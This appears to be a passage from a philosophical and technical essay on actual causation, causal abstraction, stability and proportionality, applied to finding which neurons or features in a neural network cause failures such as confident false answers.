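The routes agree in every row, and also without the trigger. The intervention *h*₁ ← 0 on its own matches no intervention on *f*, because the states with *h*₁ = 0 have *f* = 0 or *f* = 1, while an intervention on *f* picks one value and leaving *f* alone allows all three. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that every nontrivial abstraction leaves some detailed interventions without an equivalent. Here, the intervention without an equivalent is ablating a single neuron, the most common experiment on a network.

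### When one verdict translates into the other

*f* = 2 is a cause of the failure in the sum model, and the pair of neurons is a cause in the neuron model. The last row of the table is the witness for both verdicts, so the two investigators agree.

Part of this holds in general for the modified version. Suppose that each coarse variable is made up of a group of detailed variables, that the two routes agree for every intervention that sets whole groups, and that some coarse event is a cause. Its witness changes one or more coarse variables and freezes others at their actual values. A matching intervention in the detailed model sets the groups behind the changed variables to any values that map to the new coarse values, and freezes the groups behind the frozen variables at their actual values. Because the routes agree, this intervention also removes the outcome. The groups behind the coarse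 cause, taken together, therefore pass AC2 in the detailed model, and either they or some smaller part of them is a cause there.

In the second network from the discussion of dispositions, each neuron is a but-for cause by itself. *f* = 2 is again a cause, but AC3 rules out the pair of neurons because either one alone is already a cause. "The feature caused the failure" then translates into two separate causes, and an investigator who reported that the neurons caused it only jointly would be wrong.

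Translation can also fail because the Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't allow an "or" in a cause. If only one neuron had fired, *f* = 1 would mean "the first neuron and not the second, or the second and not the first". *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) restates the definition for any model in which counterfactuals make sense, and this version allows causes that contain "or" and "not".

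### When the coarse model is wrong

Doctors once regarded total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease, and experimenters tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that higher totals reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. The total combines low-density cholesterol (LDL), which raises the risk, with high-density cholesterol (HDL), which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects, so no equation that predicts heart disease from the total alone can be right about both. The verdicts at the two levels conflict because different detailed states (the LDL and HDL levels) share one coarse state (the total) but lead to different outcomes.

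The sum model has the same fault if an experimenter may set *h*₁ to −1, the value that made *h*₁ = 1 a but-for cause in the neuron model. The settings (0, 0) and (−1, 1) both give *f* = 0, but the backup switches on only with (0, 0), so the sum model's equation for *B* is wrong about (−1, 1). In the sum model, *f* = 2 is still a cause only if the backup is frozen. In this case, running the network shows that the neuron model is right.

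The whole-network model *F* = min(*D*, *U*) can also be wrong. The disposition *D* depends on the weights, not the activations, so an abstraction map to *D* needs a detailed model that has the weights as variables. Suppose retraining lowers the threshold for failure from 1 to 0, so that the network fails on every prompt. It still fails on the trigger, so *D* = 1, but for a prompt without the trigger the equation gives min(1, 0) = 0, which means no failure.

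Someone can defend a coarse model by redescribing the experiment, for example by arguing that the diet that raised HDL was not a proper intervention on total cholesterol. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate the problem in the opening dialogue of *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, where Sofia accepts that Omar has carried out the right intervention only when his data match her prediction. If everyone reasoned like this, any causal model that fits the passive observations would count as valid, and no experiment could refute it. So the investigator has to say before the experiment which actions count as setting a feature to zero, for instance whether clamping some of its neurons does.

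Most useful coarse models are slightly wrong. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses El Niño as an example. Researchers had learned a simple causal model of wind and sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific, and one of its temperature states corresponded to an El Niño. The model predicted the effects of interventions only approximately, as the ideal gas law does for real gases. An approximate model is adequate for identifying the cause of a particular failure if its errors don't affect whether that failure occurs.

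A coarse model's errors are most likely to matter when the network fails. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that almost implements an algorithm for judging whether two objects are the same, except that one mismatched pair puts it into its "same" state and it gives the wrong label. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair. But a coarse model that matched the network exactly would need a variable whose equation gives "same" for the pair, so nothing inside the model would count as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler, slightly inaccurate algorithm may explain more. However, its equation gives "different" for the pair, so the "same" state never occurs in that model, and condition AC1 of the Halpern–Pearl test excludes that state as a cause. To count it as a cause, one would have to add a variable for the network's error.

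### When both models are right

In the layer model of the example network, *R*₁ = 2 is a cause of the failure if *B* is a variable, but not if *B* is hidden in the equation for *R*₂. Both models correctly predict the effect of every intervention on *R*₁, *R*₂ and *F*, so running the network can't refute either one.

The abstraction test seems to favour the larger model. If τ drops *B* and keeps the other variables, interventions on *B* have no counterpart in the smaller model, so setting *R*₁ ← 0 and *B* ← 0 together maps to *R*₁ ← 0 alone. The joint intervention removes the failure in the larger model, but the failure remains in the smaller model under *R*₁ ← 0. The smaller model is therefore an abstraction of the larger one only if interventions on *B* are excluded.

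This criterion is too strict, since it rules out even harmless simplifications, as Beckers points out in *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020). If *C* causes *D* and *D* causes *E*, and each variable copies the one before it, the model *E* = *C* fails the test because someone could set *D* to a value different from *C*'s. The only variables one could add to a model would be effects of its last variables. Applied consistently, the criterion would rule out every model of a fire that omits a step between the match and the flames.

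Beckers proposes a test of equivalence that considers only the variables two models share. The functional part requires that the same values guarantee the same results in both models, either directly or through a chain of steps. The structural part requires that the same changes can pass from one shared variable to another, both in principle and in the actual context, with other variables at their actual values. A change may pass along several paths at once. In one of Beckers's examples, *E* = 2*C* in the small model, while in the large one *A* and *B* each copy *C* and *E* = *A* + *B*. Each copy carries only half of the change, as with the two neurons and their sum, but together they carry all of it.

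The two layer models fail the structural part. If the model includes *B*, held at its actual value of 0, changing *R*₁ from 2 to 0 changes *R*₂ from 2 to 0, which changes *F* from 1 to 0. Without *B*, the same change to *R*₁ only lowers *R*₂ to 1, and *F* doesn't change. The two models of Suzy and Billy differ in the same way, because changing Suzy's throw can change whether the bottle shatters only if the model includes the hits. So neither pair is a case of equivalent models giving different verdicts.

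So being a conservative extension is not enough for equivalence, as another of Beckers's examples also shows. In it, *B* = min(*A*, 1 − *C*) and *E* = max(*B*, *C*, *G*), so *B* behaves like Billy's rock. Eliminating *B* gives *E* = max(*A*, *C*, *G*). The two models agree about every intervention on the variables they share, but in the small model *A* = 1 guarantees *E* = 1, while in the large model it does so only if *C* = 0.

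Beckers's test doesn't settle which layer model to use, though, because its structural part holds other variables at their actual values, just as the modified Halpern–Pearl test does. Someone who thinks it unfair to hold the backup at 0 while silencing the neurons, as in the railway example, will have the same objection to Beckers's test. The test does establish that the disagreement concerns a definite fact, namely whether the neurons' output could have made a difference with the backup held fixed. In the network it could have, but the smaller model cannot express this.

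### Whether abstraction preserves actual causes

Beckers and Halpern ended their 2018 paper by suggesting that one might apply actual causation across models, for example by treating a detailed event as the cause of a coarse one. Later work has only partly developed this idea.

A variation on the rock-throwing example shows that even a good abstraction can change a verdict. Suppose we replace the two hits with one variable *H*, "some rock hits", so that *H* = max(*ST*, *BT*) and *BS* = *H*. If the experimenter may intervene on the hits only by setting both at once, the two routes agree for every permitted intervention. Yet under the modified version, the coarse model makes the two throws together the cause, while the detailed model makes Suzy's throw a cause and Billy's no part of one. This fits the general argument above, since the groups behind the coarse cause contain a real cause. But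 they also contain Billy's throw, and the coarse model doesn't show that his throw played no part.

Later research has examined when a cause found in a simplified model can be trusted. In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) note that earlier research on abstraction had not related the actual causes in a simplified model to those in the full one. Their algorithm uses two simplified models. The first includes only some of the system's real behaviours, so any witness found there is also a witness in the real system. The second includes all the real behaviours and some spurious ones, so a guarantee that holds throughout it also holds for the real system. If either check fails, the algorithm refines the model and tries again. They prove that every cause it reports is genuine, but it may miss some. In tests on three controllers,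 including a neural network that drives a car up a hill, it ran several orders of magnitude faster than a search of the full model.

This helps more with speed than with the choice of variables. Their definition also uses the earliest form of part (b) of AC2, under which naming a gate could change the verdict in the doorbell example. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) is closer to this problem. It requires an abstraction to preserve the variables that the test holds fixed, so that agreement about them in the simplified model carries over to the full one. The layer model without *B* fails this requirement because *B* is the variable that must stay at 0.

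### A feature and its neurons in one model

In the voting example, a machine computes the total, so the votes and the total can be separate variables in the same model. If *f* is only a name for *h*₁ + *h*₂, the rule against logically related variables excludes it from a model that already contains *h*₁ and *h*₂. Otherwise the model would allow someone to set both neurons to 1 and *f* to 0, which is impossible. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock similarly note in *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) that nobody can set LDL cholesterol to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180.

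Their solution is to keep all the variables and add a constraint specifying which combinations of values are possible. The total then needs no equation of its own. But if someone sets *f* to 0 while the neurons' equations still give 1 and 1, no possible state satisfies all these conditions, and every claim about the result is vacuously true.

They illustrate this with two temperature scales. The weather makes it 35 degrees Celsius, and heatstroke occurs at 40 or more. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 leaves the equations with no solution, because the Celsius equation still gives 35. They therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable by removing its equation, so that the constraint linking it to other variables determines its value. With Celsius disconnected, setting Fahrenheit to 104 forces Celsius to 40, and the patient has heatstroke.

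In the example network, disconnecting both neurons and setting *f* to 0 forces both to 0, so the backup switches on and the network fails, as it should. Setting *f* to 1 instead is an ambiguous intervention because it leaves two solutions, one for each neuron that could stay on. The ambiguity is harmless here because the network fails either way. With LDL and HDL, the same kind of ambiguity produced the contradictory diet experiments.

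The verdict can also depend on which variables one disconnects. Suppose a model contains the two neurons together with their sum and their difference, *h*₁ − *h*₂, which is actually 0, and the experimenter holds the backup at 0. Setting *h*₁ to 0 while *h*₂ keeps its value leaves a total of 1, and the network fails. Setting *h*₁ to 0 while the difference keeps its value also sets *h*₂ to 0, and the failure disappears. Beckers and colleagues give a geometrical version, in which one can change a point's horizontal coordinate by sliding it sideways, sliding it along the line to the origin, or rotating it about the origin. Two researchers who both report ablating *h*₁ might therefore have done different things if one held the other neurons fixed and the other held the remaining features fixed.

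An abstraction map already provides a constraint. We can put the detailed and coarse models side by side and allow only the states in which the coarse part is the image of the detailed part. The paper doesn't define actual causes for such models, and AC2 would need to be amended first. AC2 requires an intervention that makes the outcome false. An intervention with no solution meets this requirement vacuously, so anything could pass as a cause. Requiring at least one solution would remove this problem.

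### The findings on confident false answers, compared

The studies of confident false answers use different models, prompts and measures, so the last column of the table can only show how their claims might fit together.

| Unit | Intervention | Outcome measured | Translation or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.1% of neurons, in six models (Gao and colleagues) | multiply activations by 0 to 3 | compliance with false premises, pushback and harmful requests | may be the basis of a disposition to over-comply |
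| Neurons selected in the same way, in two other models (Cavus and colleagues) | set to zero | accuracy on trivia and biomedical questions | apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues, but a different outcome |
| "Known" direction in Gemma 2 (Ferrando and colleagues) | add it to the activations | invented facts about obscure names | would translate into neurons if those that write along the direction were known |
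| "Known" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | switch them on | a false claim about an invented person | agrees with the Gemma 2 result |
| Whole model (Artificial Analysis) | none; different models compared | share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | compatible with any of the above |

The two neuron studies come closest to contradicting each other, because suppressing the neurons generally reduced compliance in one and accuracy in the other. But Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so both results could hold in the same model. Even together, the studies don't show whether the neurons caused any particular false answer.

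Researchers could test whether the "known" direction and the selected neurons are one cause. The residual stream's strength along a given direction is a weighted sum of the activations of all earlier neurons, plus the contributions of the attention heads and the encoded input. This sum gives an abstraction map without any training, a larger version of *f* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. The coarse model could still be wrong, because later layers can also use what the same neurons add in other directions.

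An experimenter could take one false answer from a network and change the neurons in two ways that produce the same strength along the direction. If the network declines to answer in one case and repeats the false answer in the other, the direction, like total cholesterol, combines states with different effects, and the neuron-level verdict should prevail. If many such pairs give matching answers, the direction and the neurons probably describe the same cause. Any remaining disagreement would then have to come from a variable that only one of the two causal models includes, such as a later unit that counteracts the direction. The experimenter could look for it by holding later units at the values they had in the original run and repeating the test.

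## Stability as a test for variables

Adding the backup unit *B* to the layer model of the example network turned *R*₁ = 2 from a non-cause of the failure into a cause. Discovering another unit might reverse the verdict again. This suggests testing a set of variables by whether its causal verdicts stay the same after further discoveries.

Stability can mean two different things. For Halpern and Hitchcock, a causal verdict is stable if it stays the same when one adds variables to the causal model. For James Woodward, a causal relation is stable to the extent that it continues to hold as background conditions change. A relation can be fragile in Woodward's sense even if adding variables would never change the verdict on it.

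### Adding variables without changing the story

If variables can be added to a causal model without restriction, a modeler can change the verdict on what caused an outcome. Halpern shows this with the example in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock arrives. Suppose we add a variable that copies Billy's throw and is enough to shatter the bottle. Billy's throw then counts as a cause, but only because the new variable gives it a way to break the bottle that did not exist in the original case.

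A conservative extension rules out such tricks. The larger model must keep the exogenous variables and all the old endogenous ones. In any context, if all but one of the old endogenous variables are set to any values, the remaining one must take the same value in both models. Halpern proves that the two models then agree about every intervention on the old variables. Adding Billy's extra route violates this requirement, because if he throws and both hits are set to 0, the bottle survives in the old model but shatters in the new one. Halpern compares a conservative extension to a better magnifying glass, which may reveal hidden variables but doesn't change earlier observations.

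The poisoned coffee shows what a conservative extension can do. As before, survival = max(*A*, *G*), where *A* = 1 means that the assassin leaves the coffee alone and *G* = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and the antidote counts as a cause (part of one, under the modified version). Now add *N*, "the antidote neutralises poison":

*N* = min(1 − *A*, *G*)

survival = max(*A*, *N*)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives back the old equation, so the extension is conservative. But *N* is actually 0, because there was no poison to neutralise. Under the 2005 version, the test sets *A* to 0, and part (b) then requires the victim to live even when *N* is reset to 0. The victim dies, so the antidote is no longer a cause. Under the modified version, freezing *N* at 0 makes *A* = 1 a cause by itself, so minimality excludes the antidote.

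Here an extra variable removes an event from the list of causes, as a normality ordering earlier removed the antidote. The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer have argued from such cases that normality is unnecessary. Halpern disagrees, partly because no theorem shows that extra variables can always replace it. He does have such a theorem for the earliest version of the definition. Whenever that version counts a single event as a cause and the 2005 version does not, some conservative extension of the model makes the earliest version agree with the 2005 one. Adding a variable for the alert gate did this in the doorbell example.

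### A verdict that never settles

Suppose a second potential assassin also left the coffee alone, and the antidote works against either poison. The victim dies if either assassin's poison gets past the antidote. The table adds one variable at a time under the 2005 version.

| Variable added | Is the antidote a cause of survival? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none (antidote and survival only) | no | nothing in the model can kill the victim |
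| *A*₁, first assassin leaves the coffee alone | yes | with *A*₁ at 0, survival depends on the antidote |
| *N*₁, antidote neutralises the first poison | no | with *A*₁ and *N*₁ both at 0, the victim dies despite the antidote |
| *A*₂, second assassin leaves the coffee alone | yes | with *A*₂ at 0, survival depends on the antidote |
| *N*₂, antidote neutralises the second poison | no | with *A*₂ and *N*₂ both at 0, the victim dies despite the antidote |

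Each model is a conservative extension of the one above it, and adding a third assassin would start the cycle again. Halpern proves more generally that, for any two events that both happened and have no influence on each other, one can build an endless series of conservative extensions in which the first event alternates between causing the second and not causing it.

He finds this disconcerting but doubts that it matters in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock at a bottle is all it takes to shatter it, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Such discoveries should change the child's judgments about causes, but they soon run out, because people would probably have noticed any other relevant feature already.

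That last argument is weak for neural networks because careful people can overlook a dormant backup that matters a great deal, as the proof by Gong and colleagues implies.

When variables are added, verdicts are more stable under the modified version than under the 2005 version. Suppose freezing certain variables at their actual values shows that a single event is a cause. Every conservative extension agrees with the old model about interventions on the old variables, so the same witness works there too, and the event remains a cause however many variables one adds. The verdict on a single event can therefore change only once, from "not a cause" to "cause", as happened to *R*₁ = 2 and to Suzy's throw. If an engineer has shown that one neuron's activation caused a false answer, a conservative extension won't overturn that result, but it could overturn a finding that a neuron's activation was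 not a cause.

Being *part* of a cause is not protected in this way. In the table for the coffee example, the antidote is part of a cause under the modified version in exactly the rows marked "yes". Each new *N* lets one assassin's restraint pass the test alone, so the antidote is no longer part of a cause. Adding another assassin makes it part of one again.

### Excluding abnormal witnesses

Halpern limits the flipping with a normality ordering, allowing only witnesses at least as normal as the actual case. The ordering ranks worlds, which are complete assignments of values to the endogenous variables, and may leave some pairs unranked. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a commuter who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day hits bad traffic and arrives at 6:10. Either ordinary traffic or leaving at 5:20 would have prevented the late arrival. The traffic counts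 as the cause because ordinary traffic would have been a return to what is usual, while leaving at 5:20 would have been a departure from habit.

For conservative extensions, Halpern requires that no world in which a new variable differs from the value its equation gives may be at least as normal as the actual world. He proves that, under this condition, a single event that is not a cause in the smaller model cannot become one in the larger model.

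The proof has two cases. If a witness in the larger model holds the new variables at values they would have taken anyway, holding them has no effect, and the smaller model already contains the same witness. Otherwise the witness sets some new variable to a value that violates its equation, which makes the witness abnormal. This argument doesn't depend on whether the held values are actual, so it also works for the modified version. Under that version, a single event that was a cause also remains one, because its old witness is as normal as before. Adding variables therefore never changes whether a single event counts as a cause under the modified version.

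Verdicts on combinations of events are slightly less stable under the 2005 version. In Halpern's example, two scanners read a vote, a collector registers 1 if both scanners do, and the candidate wins if the vote, the first scanner or the collector is at 1. The vote, both scanners and the collector are all at 1. The first scanner's reading is a cause of the win by itself, because the win depends on it when the vote is set to 0, so the two readings together are not a minimal cause. Halpern then adds a variable for "the first scanner reads a vote that was not cast" and lets the first scanner affect the result directly only through it. Like Billy's hit, this variable stops the first reading from being a cause by itself, so the pair becomes a cause. Adding a similar variable for the collector stops the pair from being a cause. The verdict on the pair goes from no to yes to no, and Halpern proves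 that it cannot go from yes to no and back to yes.

### What the condition costs in the example network

With *B* added to the layer model, *R*₁ = 2 could count as a cause only through a witness in which the trigger is present and both *R*₁ and *B* are 0, although *B*'s equation gives 1. Halpern's condition excludes that witness, so *R*₁ = 2 is still not a cause, and the verdict is stable.

The drawback, as in the comparison with the railway switch, is that the neurons that produced the failure no longer count as causes of it, so in the neuron model no unit inside the network is a cause. If the trigger is endogenous, *U* = 1 is still a cause, but someone who opened up the network to find the faulty part has learned only that the prompt set off the failure.

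Suzy's throw has the same problem. Under the modified version, the witness for it is a world in which Billy throws and misses. In *Actual Causality* (2016), Halpern concedes that if such a world counts as abnormal, the cause becomes the two throws together, "which seems inappropriate". He replies that the world is not so abnormal, even if a miss would be abnormal in a context where Billy has perfect aim. Rosenberg and Glymour, in a review of the book, compare this to arguing "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". They add that ranking causes by their most normal witness, rather than excluding some altogether, does not make Suzy's throw the cause either. The most normal witness is the world in which neither child throws, which again picks out the two throws together.

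Their complaint seems fair, since Billy's accuracy makes the example interesting. It also shows something odd about using the condition as a test for variables. Changing a cause always breaks that variable's own equation or an earlier one, so an ordering that protected *every* equation would leave no causes at all. The condition therefore has to apply only to added variables. Suppose one investigator includes the backup from the start and another discovers it later. Under this restriction, the first may say that the neurons' output caused the failure and the second must say that it did not, although they now have the same equations for the same network.

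Halpern admits that the assumption is strong. His worlds include only endogenous variables, so a normality ordering usually ignores the context. Under the 2005 version, the witness for Suzy's throw is a world where neither child throws. Both throw in the actual context, but there is nothing strange about two children not throwing rocks. Requiring a new variable to obey its equation in this context treats what happens in this context as normal. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable, because variables that nobody mentions usually have their expected values. An assassin variable could have a third value, "not present", and any witness in which an unexpected assassin turns up with poison would then be abnormal. A backup unit is harder to classify because its expected value is 0, and the witness keeps it at 0, but its equation gives 1.

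### What is a normal activation?

Halpern and Hitchcock say that "normal" can refer to moral obligations, social conventions, prototypes or statistics. For a neuron, the statistical reading looks the most natural.

In the neuron model, the witness for the pair of neurons is the world *h*₁ = 0, *h*₂ = 0, *B* = 0, *F* = 0. The example network is in this state on every prompt without the trigger. If triggers are rare, the witness is more typical than what actually happened, so a statistical ordering over the endogenous variables would allow it. If the world also includes the trigger, the combination of the trigger with these values never occurs. Neither does the combination of the trigger with silent neurons and an active backup, which an ordinary ablation produces. Once the prompt counts as part of the state, no intervention that changes an activation produces a state the network would reach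 by itself, so we can't use how often a state occurs to judge which interventions are far-fetched.

One could instead call a state normal if it is the network's default, or if it is what the developers wanted. Switching Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features back on for the question about Karpathy's paper would restore their default state and produce the answer a developer would prefer. It would also break the equation *R* = 1 − *K*, which links those features to the "known" features, so this witness is normal by both of these standards but abnormal by one that requires the equation to hold.

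*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), in which Halpern and Hitchcock develop the normality ordering, deliberately leaves open which standard of normality applies. They consider it an advantage that people who agree about the equations can disagree about causes because they rank worlds differently. For example, when a homeowner's flowers die in hot, dry weather after a neighbour fails to water them, some philosophers call the neighbour's negligence a cause, and others call only the weather a cause. An ordering can represent either opinion. This is useful for describing how people judge, but it makes normality a poor way to settle a disagreement between two investigators who have chosen different variables for the same network.

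### Relations that survive a change of background

On Woodward's account, *C* causes *E* if there are some background conditions in which an intervention on *C* would change *E*. The wider the range of conditions in which this is true, the more stable the relation, but an unstable relation is still causal. In an example that goes back to David Lewis, a professor writes a strong letter of recommendation, and the candidate gets a job in another city, marries there, and has children who would otherwise never have existed. The children's existence depends on the letter, but almost any change along the way would have broken the connection. The connection between shooting someone at close range and the victim's death is much more stable.

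The example network gives a small illustration. The table asks whether changing each variable would change whether the network fails.

| Background | *h*₁ | *f* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ | *R*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| trigger present | no | no | yes |
| trigger present, backup held at 0 | no | yes | yes |
| trigger absent | yes | yes | yes |

The sum of the neurons has a more stable relation to the failure than one neuron does, which is a reason to prefer the sum as a variable. But *R*₂ has the most stable relation of all, and only because everything that affects the failure passes through it. Choosing variables by stability alone would always favour those close to the outcome, which explain the least. The comparison also depends on which backgrounds one includes. Only the middle row separates *f* from *h*₁, and its background occurs only when an experimenter holds the backup fixed.

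This kind of stability does not guarantee the other kind either. According to Halpern, Michael Strevens and Frederick Eberhardt found that adding variables can change what counts as a cause under Woodward's own definition.

### Do circuits and features keep their effects?

Researchers have measured how well findings about real networks hold when conditions change, mostly by repeating the search for a circuit on different data and comparing the results. They usually score the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

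*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resampled prompts to imitate the effect of a limited sample, and reports an average Jaccard index of 0.561 between the resulting circuits across models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was smaller in larger models, and training a model to follow instructions made little difference to it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in other examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a search with stability guarantees.

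Low overlap between circuits can come from a noisy search or from a network that does the same task in several ways, and only the second is instability in Woodward's sense. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, an improved search method substantially reduced the variation between batches of prompts from the same source, so much of that variation was noise. Variation from rewording the prompts comes from the split between sentence templates already seen in GPT-2 small, and searching for sparser circuits did not remove it. According to the paper, it is mostly harmless when a circuit matches the network well on average but very badly on particular prompts, because the extreme scores often come from how researchers define the measure. A bad score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the network did something unusual there.

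The investigator's choices are another source of variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that researchers who treat a discovered circuit as *the* circuit for a task may overlook equally valid circuits that other prompts or extraction settings would have produced. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, circuits of a fixed size found under different defensible choices had an instability score of 0.2746, against 0.4230 for random circuits of the same size, so the search does not select components at random. Yet the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures come from one task and one model with 156 components, and the paper makes no claim about larger models.

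A coarser variable can be more stable than the parts it summarises. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from sparse-autoencoder features in the language model Gemma-2-2B and combines the features' directions into one steering vector per layer. Steering with these vectors reduces an unwanted behaviour. The researchers drew the example prompts twice and compared the results.

| | Toxic text | Flattery |
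|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of connections | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Jaccard index of features | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Similarity of steering vectors (1 = same direction) | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

For flattery, the two searches found circuits that differed in good part but produced nearly the same vector and nearly the same effect. According to the paper, averaging over many features hides which particular connections were chosen. Similarly, when *f* replaces the two neurons, the sum can stay the same even if a different neuron carries the signal. Blaming flattery on the combined direction is therefore a more repeatable claim than blaming it on a list of features. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only two draws from the same pool of prompts.

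In both *CircuitSteer* and *Explanation Multiplicity*, the "random seed" selects the prompts. Neither experiment retrains the network from a different starting point, so neither shows whether a cause would survive retraining. Self-repair around one of GPT-2's name mover heads grew during fine-tuning, which gives some reason to doubt that it would. In Woodward's terms, this growth made the relation between that head and the answer less stable.

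*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats circuit stability as information about the model itself. It defines stability independently of any particular task or model and links it to how well a model generalises. If the link holds, a circuit that changes between similar prompts may be a sign that the model handles them in unrelated ways. The cause of one failure would then be weak evidence about the cause of the next.

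For confident false answers, features have so far been more stable than neurons. The "known" and "unknown" features in Gemma 2 carried over between quite different kinds of names, whereas the search by Cavus and colleagues selected no neuron for all three of its sets of questions, though arbitrary choices among correlated neurons must explain some of that. An engineer who wants a repair that works on many prompts still has good reason to start with the "known" features. Stability is less useful for finding what caused one particular false answer, because a neuron can cause that answer without mattering on any other run.

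## Proportionality as a test for variables

Even a very stable causal claim can contain the wrong amount of detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo raised this problem in 1992 with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. When it pecks at a scarlet patch, we could say that it pecked because the patch was scarlet or because the patch was red. The second claim seems better, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson patch too. Saying that it pecked because the patch was coloured would be too general, since the pigeon ignores blue. For a pigeon that pecked only at scarlet, the first claim would be right. Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to produce the effect and no more.

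The same choice comes up inside a neural network. For example, before a network gave a confident false answer, a thousand neurons had particular activations, a feature they write to had a certain strength, and that feature was active rather than inactive. These may be three descriptions of the same state, each less detailed than the last.

### Definitions of proportionality

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* sets out Yablo's definition, which uses the idea of screening off. Red screens off scarlet from the peck, because if the patch had been red without being scarlet, the pigeon would still have pecked. A cause is "enough" if it screens off every more specific version of itself, and "required" if no more general version screens it off. A proportional cause is both enough and required, so scarlet is not proportional to the peck, because red screens it off and it is therefore not required.

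List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give a simpler test. The presence of *C* makes a difference to *E* if

- (i) *E* occurs in every relevantly similar situation with *C*, and
- (ii) *E* is absent from every relevantly similar situation without *C*.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and only doses of 150 mg or more cure the patient. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails (i), because 100 mg doesn't cure anybody. "Exactly 150 mg" fails (ii), because patients who take 200 mg also recover. "At least 150 mg" passes both.

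List and Menzies apply this to a case much like a feature and its neurons. Researchers at Caltech recorded from neurons in monkeys' brains and used the firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many sequences of firing give the same rate, so many neural patterns can realise the same intention. On a principle that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended, the particular pattern caused the reach and the intention did not. List and Menzies reply that the pattern is like "exactly 150 mg". If another pattern had realised the same intention, the monkey would have reached for the same target, so on their account the intention caused the reach, not the pattern.

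James Woodward treats proportionality as a condition on variables. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) quotes a version in which the cause variable should (a) convey accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur, and (b) convey only that. If the effect occurs for any shade of red, a variable with a separate value for every shade violates (b), because going from scarlet to crimson doesn't change the effect. Woodward's later essay *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two faults. A claim may assert a dependence that doesn't exist, as when it cites "coloured" as the cause, or omit one that does, as when it cites "scarlet" and leaves out the other reds.

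### A measure in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, brought in information theory to measure how specific a cause is to its effect. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, show how to get a measure of proportionality from the same quantities. The starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable's value:

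*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Now let an experimenter set *X* at random. The mutual causal information is the amount by which knowing the setting reduces the uncertainty about *Y*, and dividing it by the entropy of the two variables together gives a score between 0 and 1:

*I*(*Y*; *X̂*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X̂*)

proportionality = *I*(*Y*; *X̂*) / *H*(*Y*, *X̂*)

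The hat means that interventions set the values of *X*, so a common cause of *X* and *Y* can't inflate the result. The score is 1 if the values of the cause and the effect correspond one to one.

Suppose the trigger is present in the example network, the backup *B* is held at 0, and a separate fair coin toss sets each of the two neurons to 0 or 1. The network fails unless both neurons are at 0, so it fails with probability 3/4, and *H*(*F*) is 0.811 bits.

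| Cause variable | Its own entropy | Information about the failure | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 1.000 | 0.311 | 0.21 |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ as a pair | 2.000 | 0.811 | 0.41 |
| *f* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 1.500 | 0.811 | 0.54 |
| whether *f* is at least 1 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.00 |

The last three variables are equally informative about the failure, and only the last has no surplus detail.

These numbers depend on the probabilities that the coins give each value. Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined without a probability distribution over its states, and Gebharter and Eronen use the frequencies at which the values actually occur. On ordinary runs of the example network, *f* is always 0 or 2. With those frequencies and *B* still held at 0, *f* also scores 1, because *f* = 1, the value that made it wasteful, never occurs. Someone therefore has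 to decide whether *f* = 1 is a serious possibility before using the measure to criticize *f* = 2.

### Why minimality doesn't secure it

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, *f* = 2 is a cause of the failure in the sum model, although *f* = 1 would have been sufficient. Condition AC3 doesn't prevent this, because it removes surplus variables but not surplus detail in their values. The event *f* = 2 involves a single variable, so AC3 has nothing to remove. Likewise, if a patient takes 200 mg of the drug, "the dose was 200 mg" is a but-for cause of the recovery and passes AC3.

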